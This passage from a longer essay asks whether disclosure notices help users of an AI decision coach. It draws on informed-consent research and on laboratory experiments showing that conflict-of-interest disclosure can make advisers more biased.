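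A notice from Mira's coach could be much shorter than these documents. The five sample statements total fewer than 80 words, which take about twenty seconds to read, and the coach could display them before its first question. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a 2013 experiment that suggests displaying them would help. When people had to click a link to see a policy, almost 80% agreed without clicking. When the policy appeared on the screen, they spent close to a minute on its 451 words, long enough to read about half of it.

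So people do look at a short text when they have to get past it to continue. Whether they see a disclosure about a coach depends on where the designer puts it, and current practice isn't encouraging. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, compared the interfaces and policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek to see how the companies handle what people confide. The interfaces encourage users to confide, while the companies reserve broad rights over the conversations in fine print that most users will never read. Most users would also miss a sentence there about the order of a coach's questions.

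### Understanding

Medical researchers have closely studied whether people understand what they are told about a procedure, because patients must give informed consent before joining a trial. In many trials, staff have to explain beforehand that treatments are assigned by chance and that some patients will get a placebo, an inactive treatment. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies that asked patients, or the parents of child patients, what they had agreed to.

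| What people had to know | Share who knew it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
| Their data would stay confidential | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
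| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| What a placebo is for | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

People knew what they were free to do better than they knew how the trial worked. The intervals are wide and the studies varied a lot, so the exact ranking means little, but people understood placebo and randomisation least, and earlier reviews had found the same weakness. Some of the higher figures are probably too high. On several of these points, people did worse when they had to answer in their own words instead of picking from a list.

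Tam and colleagues expected understanding to have improved, but they found no improvement over thirty years, despite new guidelines and many attempts to improve consent. They suggest that understanding may already be as high as it can get, that trials may have become harder to explain, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that the data may have been too limited to show an improvement.

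Later work gives no reason to think things have changed. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that used questionnaires to test knowledge. The share of people who understood randomisation ranged from 10% in one study to 96% in another. The 10% came from a study of Argentine rheumatology patients, in which 51.4% rated their own knowledge of the trial as high but only 14.3% scored high. In *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)*, patients averaged 25 out of 100 on blinding (not telling people which treatment they are getting), whether they had consented in writing or aloud.

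A designer therefore couldn't check whether Mira had understood a notice just by asking her. Shiely, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Trial participants' self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets*, found that people may report understanding a description of randomisation very well and still find it unacceptable, especially if it mentions gambling or luck. People might likewise object to a notice saying that a coach tossed a coin to decide whether to begin with gains or losses, even if they said they understood it.

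The five statements for Mira's coach probably differ in difficulty, as the parts of a consent form do. Telling her that she is talking to an AI is like telling a patient that he is in a study. The statement she most needs, that another design would have changed at least 20 answers in 100, is closer to randomisation, because she has to think about a conversation she didn't have and about other people. If nearly half of trial participants don't understand randomisation after a member of staff has explained it, many users wouldn't understand this statement either.

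### Applying it to oneself

A person can understand a procedure and still not believe that she is going through it. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, a report of a lecture by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, describes an interview with a 25-year-old college graduate who had joined a trial of two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She knew that the study was meant to find out which treatment worked best, and she mentioned the placebo and the random assignment without prompting. But when the interviewer asked how the researchers would choose her medication, she said she had no idea, added "I hope it isn't by chance", and supposed that each patient would get what she needed. Asked what "random" meant, she correctly said that it was like a lottery. She then wondered aloud whether her study worked that way and decided that it didn't.

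Appelbaum and his colleagues named this mistake the therapeutic misconception. In the definition that *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* quotes from them, a person who makes it misses the difference between research and ordinary treatment and so "inaccurately attributes therapeutic intent to research procedures". A doctor picks a drug to suit the patient, whereas a trial follows a protocol that limits how far anyone can tailor the treatment. Of 88 people in psychiatric studies whom Appelbaum's group surveyed in the 1980s, 40% expected the researchers to assign treatments according to patients' needs, and half expected them to adjust the dose that way. Critics thought this might be peculiar to psychiatric patients, but the group later found it in trials for all sorts of conditions. In a 2012 study at four medical centres, about half the participants showed some form of it. (Tam and colleagues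 found that 62.4% of people had no therapeutic misconception, but they used the term for not realising that success is uncertain, which is a different mistake.)

Murphy, McCaughan and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, interviewed 16 patients and 18 doctors and nurses in Belfast. One patient remembered hearing that a computer would make a random selection, but thought it would choose treatments to suit each person. The patient explained that staff would enter details of a person's condition and "the computer will say this will be more appropriate". The patient thought a high symptom score would tend to lead to the more severe arm of the trial.

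More information may not fix this. *Why Is Therapeutic Misconception So Prevalent?* (2015) argues that the main cause is a difference in how researchers and patients think about a trial, rather than poor disclosure or incompetent patients. Researchers think of it as a way to test a treatment, while patients think about their own illness and interpret what they hear accordingly. The Belfast patient did this even with a fact that should have changed their understanding.

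Users of a personalised coach could easily make the same mistake. Suppose Mira reads that the coach always asks about losses before gains, and can repeat this when asked. The coach then remembers her friends' names and asks a good question about a remark she made about her work. By the end she may think it started with losses because it could tell how much she stood to lose. Her mistake would be more understandable than the patients', since much of her conversation really is tailored to her. She would be right that the follow-up questions were chosen for her but wrong to think the order was too, and nothing in the conversation would help her tell the difference. Many users also seem willing to credit an AI with insight into people, as most participants in Yun and colleagues' study did.

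Mira is in a better position than the Belfast patients in some ways. She isn't hoping that the coach will save her life, as some of them hoped their trial would, and she has no oncologist to please. She can also start a new conversation and see whether the coach begins the same way. A designer could find out how many users make the mistake by asking them, after a session, why the coach put its questions in that order. If someone who had read the notice an hour earlier answered "Because I have a lot to lose", that would suggest they had made it.

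Even if Mira accepts that the order is fixed, she may misjudge how much it matters. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes Horng and Grady's distinction between the therapeutic misconception and "therapeutic misestimation", in which a person understands that she is in a trial but badly overestimates the chance of benefit or underestimates the risk. Horng and Grady think the misconception is always an ethical problem, while how much a misestimation matters depends on its size and on who makes it. A professional violinist who underestimates the chance of nerve damage in her fingertips has more to lose than most patients. Mira would be making a misestimation if she thought the order changed two answers in 100 when it changes at least 20. That might not harm someone who was always going to stay, but it could mislead someone who was close to undecided.

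### Should anyone bother with disclosure?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think results like these show that mandated disclosure is a mistake. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that it works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, firms present them well, and people read, understand and use them, and that all of this hardly ever happens together. Many people don't want to study a decision in detail and would prefer advice. A notice full enough to inform them is too much to take in. Short notices don't solve this, because people get so many of them, and lawmakers consider each new one as if it were the only one.

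According to Bakos and colleagues, Ben-Shahar argued in 2009 that rules meant to give people more opportunity to read contracts are useless and possibly dangerous, because people don't read contracts even when the internet makes it easy. One danger is that disclosure replaces something better. Disclosure costs a government little and few people object to it, so a regulator might require the maker of Mira's coach to publish the order of its questions and never investigate how that order affects people. A disclaimer might also raise people's confidence in the coach.

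The best reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that some ways of informing people work better than others. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, collected 54 attempts to improve consent, all tested in randomised trials, and could pool 22 of them. Longer discussions raised understanding by 0.53 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.84), on a scale similar to Cohen's d. Videos and computer presentations raised it by 0.30, but they may have had no effect, since the interval ran from −0.23 to 0.84. Better consent forms, mostly simpler and better laid out, raised it by 1.73.

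An effect of 1.73 is so large that, if scores followed a bell curve, the average reader of an improved form would outscore about 96% of people given an ordinary one. But the large gains came mainly from simulations, in which people read a form for a study they weren't going to join. Four of the trials that Nishimura and colleagues list tested a simplified form on people deciding whether to join a real study. Scores in those trials rose by one to three percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Simpler wording is worth having, but it is unlikely to produce an effect close to 1.73.

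Conversation has better support. A telephone call with an oncology nurse raised the average score from 66% to 83% in a trial with 230 cancer patients who were considering a real study. In a related method, teach-back, the patient explains the procedure in her own words and the clinician corrects her. The closest method in the review was a quiz that elderly volunteers had to repeat, up to three times, if they got anything wrong. They averaged 89%, compared with 69% for those who took it once, though some may have memorized the answers without understanding them. Two small trials of questions and feedback with psychiatric patients found gains of about ten points that could have been due to chance.

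These trials tested knowledge, and the woman in Appelbaum's interview would have passed most of their tests. In *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (2017), Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues tried to reduce the misconception itself. They showed 74 patients a 12-minute slideshow explaining that researchers assign treatments by chance, limit doses and keep doctors from knowing who gets which treatment, and that they do this to get valid results, not to improve anyone's care. These patients and 80 others then went through the ordinary consent procedure for an imaginary trial. On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more misconception, the slideshow group averaged 24.9 and the others 30.9. (The abstract gives 26.4 for the slideshow group.) The difference is roughly 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations, or two or three of the ten questions changing from wrong to right.

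Explaining the reasons behind a procedure before describing it therefore reduces the misconception somewhat. A coach could do the same, for example by telling Mira that it asks everyone about losses first, whatever they have said, and why the designer chose that order. But nobody in the study was joining a real trial, and the slideshow made no significant difference to how many people were willing to take part (52% against 56%), although Christopher and colleagues hadn't designed the study to detect small changes. They were pleased, because researchers had worried about losing volunteers. The result is less encouraging for someone who hoped that better understanding would lead people to decide differently.

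Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, then, about the disclosure firms usually provide, but their case is weaker against an unhurried explanation followed by questions. Such explanations take time, however. A 12-minute introduction to a 20-minute conversation would put off most users, and a nurse on the telephone would cost more than the coach.

An AI coach could do the explaining and quizzing itself. The only similar attempt in Nishimura and colleagues' review is a 2009 trial in which a computerised character explained a consent form. The character raised scores from 39% to 42% among 18 volunteers. That is far too few people to settle anything, and today's language models are much better at explaining. But Mira would then be learning about the coach's influence from the coach, which could also affect how serious she thought that influence was.

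### What a short notice leaves out

Helen Nissenbaum, one of the three philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence, described another obstacle, which she called the transparency paradox, in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011). If a privacy policy describes everything a company does with people's data, including the exceptions and the partners it shares the data with, hardly anyone will read or understand it. A summary that people can understand has to leave out details, and those may be the ones that would have changed a reader's mind.

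A notice for Reflecti-Mate, the agent that steers people towards whatever they have neglected, could read "I sometimes ask about things you have said little about", which is easy to understand. But the program measures neglect by counting thoughts and elaborations, so if a user mentions the rent only once because it settles the matter, the agent may return to practical concerns as if she had overlooked them. To predict this, she would need to know the categories and the scoring formula, and including those would make the notice harder to understand.

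Designers often try to avoid this difficulty by putting a link to the full version under the summary. The link helps researchers and journalists, who may find a problem and publicise it. Few people opened the software licences, so the link won't do much for Mira directly.

The paradox is less severe for a statement about effects. "Had I asked about gains first, at least 20 in 100 people would have answered differently" doesn't explain how the coach works, but it gives Mira most of what she needs to decide how far to trust her answer. It also leaves out whom the order affects. If nearly all of the 20 had been undecided at the start, the figure is too low for an undecided user and too high for everyone else. Another sentence could fix that, but there might be a similar fact about age or the kind of decision, and the designer eventually has to choose which facts to leave out.

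### What the designer doesn't know

It is much easier to explain fully how a drug trial assigns treatments than how an AI coach was designed. The sentence "A computer will assign your treatment at random" is hard to believe, as the Belfast patient showed, but it is a complete account of how patients get their treatments.

No such sentence exists for a conversation with a language model. The model calculates each reply using billions of numbers, which its makers set by training it on huge amounts of text, not by writing rules. The calculation takes in the designer's instructions and everything the user has typed. Nobody can tell from the numbers that the model will dwell on friendship with one person and on salary with the next. The firm that offers the coach may not have trained the model. Nepal and colleagues' career agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so whoever wrote its instructions was adding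 to behavior that OpenAI had already trained into the model.

A designer can still study what the coach does across many conversations, as Nepal and colleagues did when they found all that praise. But that yields averages, and Mira wants to know about her own session. The designer could get a little closer by rerunning the model a hundred times from a certain point in her conversation and counting how often it asked about her friends. If it did so in 90 runs, the question was no accident. But the designer can't repeat Mira's side of the conversation in the same way, so this wouldn't show what she would have concluded after a different question. Asking the coach why it raised her friends wouldn't help much either. It would produce a reason, probably a sensible one, by the same kind of calculation that produced the question, and that reason might not describe what actually happened.

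An honest designer would therefore have to admit in the notice that they don't know all the ways the coach may influence Mira. She could say the same of her sister, and the admission gives her no idea which way to adjust. The designer can be exact only about the parts that don't depend on the model, such as a fixed opening question or the scoring rule in Reflecti-Mate. Scripting more of the conversation would let the notice cover more of it, but would also make the coach more like the older tools with fixed prompts.

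## Does having to disclose an interest make an adviser more honest?

A notice that few people read or understand could still help them if having to publish it made the designer behave better. Mira's employer pays for her coach and saves money if she stays. This gives the designer a conflict of interest, because advice that benefits the designer may not serve Mira. If the designer had to tell every user about the payment, embarrassment alone might lead them to order the questions more fairly. Researchers have tested this idea on human advisers, mostly in laboratory games about coins, houses and dots, where the experimenters know the right answer and can measure how far the advice is from it.

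### The coin jars

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess what jars of coins were worth. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who each acted as either an adviser or an estimator throughout. In each of six rounds, the advisers took turns examining a jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. They knew that the jar held between $10 and $30. The experimenter shuffled these reports and gave one to each estimator. The estimators then saw the jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and guessed its value.

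Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of a jar's true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were more than $5 out. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, so both sides wanted an accurate guess. The other advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Some of their estimators saw a line in large bold type, directly under the suggestion, saying that the adviser's pay depended on how high the guess was. The rest learned nothing about the adviser's pay. Advisers also privately recorded what they thought each jar was worth, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare their beliefs with their advice.

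| Average per jar (true average: $18.16) | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

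Advisers who did not disclose their conflict suggested values about $3.30 above what they privately believed, while those who disclosed it suggested values about $7.10 above. Estimators who read the disclosure moved about $2.50 further from the advice, a difference that could be due to chance, but the advice had risen by $4. These estimators earned about a fifth less than those who knew nothing of the conflict, and their advisers earned about a quarter more than advisers who did not disclose. Both differences in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

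With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but the typical error was larger. Nearly everyone undervalued the jars, so inflated advice pulled the average up towards the truth, while individual guesses missed by more in both directions. An estimator who sensibly cut an inflated figure could therefore end up further from the truth than one who believed it. The researchers recalculated the earnings as if each jar were worth what the advisers without a conflict thought it was. On that basis, disclosure clearly helped advisers and hurt estimators, who earned $1.42 instead of $1.89.

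### Houses, and a replication

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) switched from coins to house prices, which people judge better. Cain's dissertation reports a version with 261 participants and four houses near the university, which had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. Advisers saw everything the estimators saw, plus the tax assessment and recent sales of similar homes. Each pair stayed together for all four houses, so estimators had a chance to learn what their adviser was like. Advisers had to copy out the disclosure by hand.

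Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had disclosed it suggested $255,000. This time the estimators clearly did discount the advice more when they knew about the conflict, by about $25,600 instead of $11,200. That is some $14,000 of extra caution against $19,000 of extra exaggeration. Their final estimates were about $8,000 higher with disclosure, though that difference could be chance, and their earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house. (The figures don't subtract exactly because some advisers' reports went to two estimators.)

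Sunita Sah later repeated the main study by Cain and colleagues and published the result in the *Journal of Economic Psychology*. Advisers again exaggerated more when they had to disclose. Sah found little or no sign that disclosure changed how accurate the estimators were or how much they discounted the advice. When she pooled the two studies, however, estimators had earned less with disclosure. The evidence that disclosure worsened the advice is therefore stronger than the evidence about how it hurt the estimators.

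### Why a warning can make advice worse

Cain and colleagues propose two explanations. According to the first, moral licensing, most advisers hold back a little because they don't like misleading people. Once they have warned someone about their interest, exaggerating seems fair, so they stop holding back. This wouldn't apply to completely selfish advisers, who have no scruples about misleading people in the first place.

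The other explanation, strategic exaggeration, is that an adviser expects the warning to make people discount the advice, and inflates it to compensate. This doesn't involve scruples. Suppose an adviser wants an estimator to guess $20. Without disclosure, the adviser might suggest $20. If the adviser expects disclosure to make the estimator discount the suggestion by a fifth, the adviser needs to suggest $25. An estimator who then discounts it by only a tenth will guess $22.50, and will be worse off than without the warning.

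Neither effect is inevitable. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* examined each mechanism separately by asking advisers how they expected people to react to their advice. The advisers did not expect disclosure to change people's reactions much, and they did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosing their interests. They gave deceptive advice equally often with and without disclosure.

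Advisers in the coin experiment may also have deceived themselves. Those with a conflict of interest privately valued the jars at over a dollar more than the others did, even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy. The difference could be chance, but if it is real, they believed some of their own exaggeration.

### When disclosure improves advice

In the coin and house experiments, advisers risked almost nothing by exaggerating. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, gave investors a way to punish their advisers. Each of the 101 investors had 100 points, worth $10, and could stake any amount on guessing a hidden number. A guess within 10 of the number doubled the stake, and a worse guess halved it. The adviser knew the number lay between 26 and 50, but earned a bonus of 40% of the investor's guess, as long as the investor staked something.

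Some investors could also decide in advance to punish bad advice. If they then lost money, they lost another 10 points, and the adviser lost 25 points if the advice had been more than 10 away from the true number. An adviser who pushed a guess from 38, the middle of the range, to 100 would gain only 24.8 points, so the fine would cancel the gain from even the most successful exaggeration.

Without disclosure, the advice was on average 20 away from 38, whether or not investors could impose fines. It was 15 away with disclosure alone and 10 away with both disclosure and the possibility of fines. Investors' guesses improved only when they had both. Only 15% of the investors who knew about the conflict chose to punish, so the threat was apparently enough to improve the advice.

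Disclosure alone did no harm here, and Church and Kuang think this is because investors could keep their money. When investors knew about the conflict and could not impose fines, 22% staked nothing, which cost the adviser the bonus. The estimators in the coin experiment did not have that choice.

Reputation can also make advisers more honest, though the evidence is mixed. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, reproduced the harmful effect of disclosure but found that it shrank or even reversed when advisers had experience and a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found nearly the opposite. In their experiment, 36 advisers estimated the value of two jars for clients who had to choose one. Advisers earned 75 cents for each client who picked them and another 50 cents if that client then chose jar A. Clients rated their advisers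 from one to five stars, and an extra star made the next client about 32 percentage points more likely to choose that adviser.

Advisers showed no bias towards jar A when clients did not know about the bonus, but when clients did know, advisers valued the same jar about 52 cents higher as jar A than as jar B. Concern for their reputation had been keeping them honest, and disclosure seems to have given them an excuse to be biased. Clients did not punish them for it, since average ratings were almost the same in both groups (3.4 and 3.5 stars). The experiment was small, and Deck and Tracy warn that the result might not hold where advisers have more to gain from a biased answer.

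Professional norms may also explain the conflicting results. Sah's *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019) suggests that disclosure reminds advisers of what they think people in their position should do. When they had to disclose, volunteers playing financial advisers tended to become more biased, while those playing medical advisers tended to become less biased. Professionals in both fields, who are often trained to put clients first, typically became less biased.

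### Turning the conflict down

All the advisers so far were unable to avoid their conflicts of interest, but a doctor can refuse to see a drug company's sales representative. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what difference having that choice makes. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned exactly how many were filled in. They then advised people who had seen only nine of the dots and who earned $5 for a guess within 10 of the correct number.

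In the first experiment, every adviser had to accept a conflict of interest. They earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. As before, disclosure made the advice worse. The average suggestion was 92 too high with disclosure and 29 too high without it.

In the second experiment, advisers could choose to earn $5 if the person they advised guessed accurately, or $10 if that person guessed at least 100 too high. When nobody would know their choice, 63% took the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest, but only 33% took it when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average suggestion fell from 62 too high to 8 too high, and the share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Advisers who turned down the $10 option earned less on average, and most gave an ethical reason for their choice.

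A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added voluntary disclosure. The share of advisers who accepted the conflict of interest was 39% without disclosure, 16% when they had to disclose, and about 24% when they could choose whether to disclose. When disclosure was voluntary, every adviser who had refused the conflict told the other person so. Much of the effect of disclosure came before anyone received advice, because fewer advisers took on a conflict that gave them something to gain from misleading people.

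Sah and Loewenstein suggest that having to disclose a gift deters advisers more when the temptation is larger, since a holiday paid for by a drug company looks much worse than a free pen. But in American states that published payments to doctors, according to a study that Deck and Tracy cite, payments fell for doctors who had been taking less than $100 and rose for those who had been taking more. Disclosure therefore seems to have reduced small payments more reliably than large ones. Perhaps the doctors with most to gain cared least about appearances, or perhaps companies concentrated their money on doctors who were still willing to accept it.

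### Provable lies and sincere bias

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure did well in several of the favourable studies because it was unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range containing the true value, and many still gave figures outside it. When the people they advised later saw the true value, they knew their adviser had lied. Church and Kuang's game had rules that defined bad advice and an automatic fine for it. In some of Sah's studies, the medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better for the patient, while the financial advisers could plausibly believe their own advice.

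Such clarity is rare outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker think that many doctors with ties to opioid makers reasonably, or at least plausibly, believed that the drugs were right for patients in pain. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still recommended buying its shares, and many may have believed their own advice. In Cain and Banker's view, conflicts of interest are dangerous for "people prone to unintentional bias—basically everyone". Advisers who are sincerely biased have no reason to feel ashamed of lying, and nobody else can prove that they lied.

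This would help explain why reputation worked in Koch and Schmidt's experiment but not in Deck and Tracy's, which used jars of coins because an adviser could always claim an honest mistake. Deck and Tracy's clients learned the value of the rejected jar only to within $2, so they could seldom be sure that they had chosen badly. The first dots experiment doesn't quite fit this explanation, because its advisers knew the exact number and every wrong answer was a deliberate lie. Disclosure still made them lie more. Like the coin advisers, they were dealing with someone who had no good way of catching and punishing them. The risk of exposure may therefore matter more than whether the adviser knows the truth.

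Cain and Banker's criticism also has less force against the experiments in which advisers could decline the conflict of interest. The improvement there came largely from advisers who refused the money, which didn't require anyone to catch them lying. But advisers may find it easier to refuse a payment when they know that taking it means lying, because those who expect to stay objective have less reason to give up the money.

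### From advisers to designers

A coach is software, so any moral licensing would have to happen among the people who design it. Suppose an engineer at the firm worries that asking about losses first favours the employer, and proposes alternating the order. Her colleagues might have agreed before the firm disclosed who pays, but now one of them can answer that the firm has already told users about the employer. The firm could use the same answer to justify not measuring which side the coach favours, or keeping a stopping rule that ends the conversation as soon as a user says she will stay.

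Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, points out that advisers like disclosure partly because it lets them carry on as before while feeling absolved of responsibility. A firm may care more about its legal position than about its conscience. According to an extract from the 2005 article in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*, disclosure can reduce an adviser's legal liability and can often delay larger reforms. If the firm's lawyers say that the notice protects it, the best practical argument for the engineer's proposal no longer holds.

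Strategic exaggeration could happen without anyone deciding to exaggerate. Suppose the employer wants people to stay, and the firm judges each version of the coach by how many users decline outside offers. After the firm adds the notice, the figure drops from 60 in 100 to 55 (these numbers are made up). The team tries several new sets of questions and keeps the one that brings the figure back to 60, which cancels the effect of the notice even though the notice is true. The advisers in the experiments had to predict how far people would discount their advice, but this team could measure it.

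None of these experiments used a firm as the adviser, and the advice was a number or a recommendation rather than a series of questions, so any claim about how the results would carry over to a reflection tool is a guess. Cain expects groups of advisers to be at least as bad as individuals, because in laboratory games groups cooperate less with other groups than individuals do with each other, but he calls the case plausible rather than indisputable. A design team also never meets Mira, and Sah and Loewenstein note that such distance tends to make advice more biased. But a team may include a trained counsellor who believes that clients come first and takes the notice as a reminder of that. To test this, researchers could tell a random half of a group of product teams that users will learn who pays, then ask all the teams to choose between versions of a coach.

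### What could correct a designer

The people who guessed the value of a jar could later find out what was in it. House buyers get less feedback, as Cain points out, because they rarely learn the eventual price of the houses they decided against. Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality buyers can't judge even after they have it, such as a repair that may not have been needed. Mira's conclusion is an extreme case. If she declines the job, she will find out what staying is like, but not what moving would have been like or what she would have decided if the coach had started with gains. She couldn't tell from being happy at home, or from the designer's totals, whether the order had decided the matter.

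Without that feedback, reputation mostly rewards other things. Users can find out that a coach lied about rents in another city and warn each other, or report that it was rude or dull. But if it quietly steered them, they have nothing to report, and they may give it five stars because it led them to a decision they now like. The employer, which pays for the coach, can count how many people stayed and may renew the contract because of that number. So the firm's reputation for influencing decisions is with the employer rather than with Mira, and protecting it rewards the firm for steering her.

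Sanctions have a similar problem. Church and Kuang could fine advisers because they knew the correct number was 32 and counted advice as bad if it was more than 10 away. A regulator has no correct answer to compare Mira's decision with. It could require the firm to test both orders on similar groups of users, but a difference between the groups wouldn't show which one the coach had misled, since neither order is neutral.

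A regulator could still punish a false statement, such as a claim that nobody outside the firm pays for the coach or that the coach asks its questions in random order. It could also search the firm's messages for evidence that the designer chose the order to please the employer. The threat of fines might deter provable lies like these, which are the kind Cain and Banker have in mind. But a designer who sincerely believes that people overlook their losses, and who also profits from that belief, would leave no such message to find.

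Avoiding the conflict of interest is a more promising remedy because it doesn't depend on knowing what Mira would otherwise have concluded. The firm could turn down the employer's money and charge users directly, and an accountant could check that it had. The firm would then have no stake in whether she stays, though a monthly subscription might give it a reason to keep her undecided.

The advisers in *Nothing to Declare* refused conflicts when they knew that the person they were advising would see their choice. A firm that expects nobody to read its notice has less reason to refuse the money. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can also say nothing and hope that users don't wonder why. Sah and Loewenstein mention that films released without advance screenings for critics earn more than films with bad reviews, because some filmgoers don't take the lack of screenings as a bad sign.

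A firm with no stake in Mira's decision would still have to choose the order of its questions. The drift towards personal concerns that Rahman and colleagues found in chatbot conversations didn't depend on anyone profiting from it. Such a firm could truthfully tell Mira that nobody gains if she stays, even if she stays because of its coach.

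## Can disclosure make people trust or follow the influence it reveals?

If Mira's coach tells her that her employer pays for it, she could understand this and end up more likely to stay in her job than if she had never known. The disclosure could make her trust the coach more, or it could make her trust the coach less but find it harder to go against its advice. Researchers have found both reactions to disclosures by human advisers, but they have also found many disclosures that only made people wary.

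Someone who trusts a coach too much needs a reason to doubt it, but someone who already doubts it and complies anyway needs an easier way to refuse.

### Disclosure as a credential

*Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports one field study and five experiments with online blogs. The disclosures were short, clear and conspicuous, as many regulators want, but they competed with the rest of the post for readers' attention. People who read a post with a disclosure trusted the blogger more, and thought better of the recommendation and the sponsor, than people who read a post without one. They apparently took the disclosure as a sign of expertise, perhaps because they assumed companies pay bloggers who know their subject. The effect weakened when readers thought the disclosure over.

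However, disclosure lowered trust in the reviewer in another study of sponsored reviews, the online experiment in *Effects of Different Sponsorship Disclosure Message Types on Consumers’ Trust and Attitudes*. That fits the theory in van Reijmersdal, Fransen and colleagues' *Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content in Blogs* (2016) that a disclosure makes readers recognise an attempt to persuade them and then resist it. The conflicting results could both be right if some readers think about the sponsor while others only notice that the blogger has one.

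Surgeons can also gain trust by admitting a bias. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, 2016) used recorded consultations and a randomised laboratory experiment to study what happens when doctors say that their specialty may bias them. Patients trusted these doctors more and became more likely to choose the treatment the doctor specialised in, even though the doctor had warned of a possible bias towards it.

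A disclosure can also seem like a sign of honesty, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) point out in *The Limits of Transparency*, and sometimes it is one. Suppose 100 firms sell coaches paid for by employers, and 50 of the firms are scrupulous. All the scrupulous firms disclose who pays, but only 10 of the others do. Of the 60 firms that disclose, 50 are scrupulous, so Mira would be right to think better of a firm that did. If the law made every firm disclose, she could learn nothing about a firm's scruples from its notice. Even without such a law, a firm's candor about money wouldn't show her that its questions were fair.

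There is less evidence that people actually reason like this. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019) played 785 people recordings of a doctor who stood to gain from the treatment he recommended. Listeners rated their trust in him at 3.91 out of 5 when he didn't disclose this, 3.41 when he did, and 3.47 when he did and they knew the law required it. These figures give no sign that people trusted him more for volunteering the information.

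Of the five statements Mira's coach could make, the description of its steps seems the most likely to gain users' trust as a credential would, because it sounds like a professional method. A user who skims it could easily feel reassured. This is a guess, since nobody has tested the effect.

### Do AI disclaimers create overconfidence?

Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that something similar happens with AI. In this account, some readers who see a warning that information "may be inaccurate or incomplete" conclude that the system knows its own limits, and so trust it more. The idea is plausible, but the study gives it little support.

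Todkar's 52 respondents, mostly highly educated men, gave 378 ratings of short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and the others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. Average trust was high, at 3.94 out of 5. Todkar doesn't report how trust in the AI texts differed with and without disclaimers, which is the comparison needed to tell whether disclaimers create overconfidence.

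The study reports instead how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them, and where it was placed made no significant difference to their ratings. People rated the influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer, so they can't have been answering the question as intended. The claim about overconfidence is based on written comments, such as one from a respondent who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. At least one person reacts this way, but we don't know how many others do, or whether they outnumber the people who become more careful after reading a disclaimer.

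### When disclosure lowers trust

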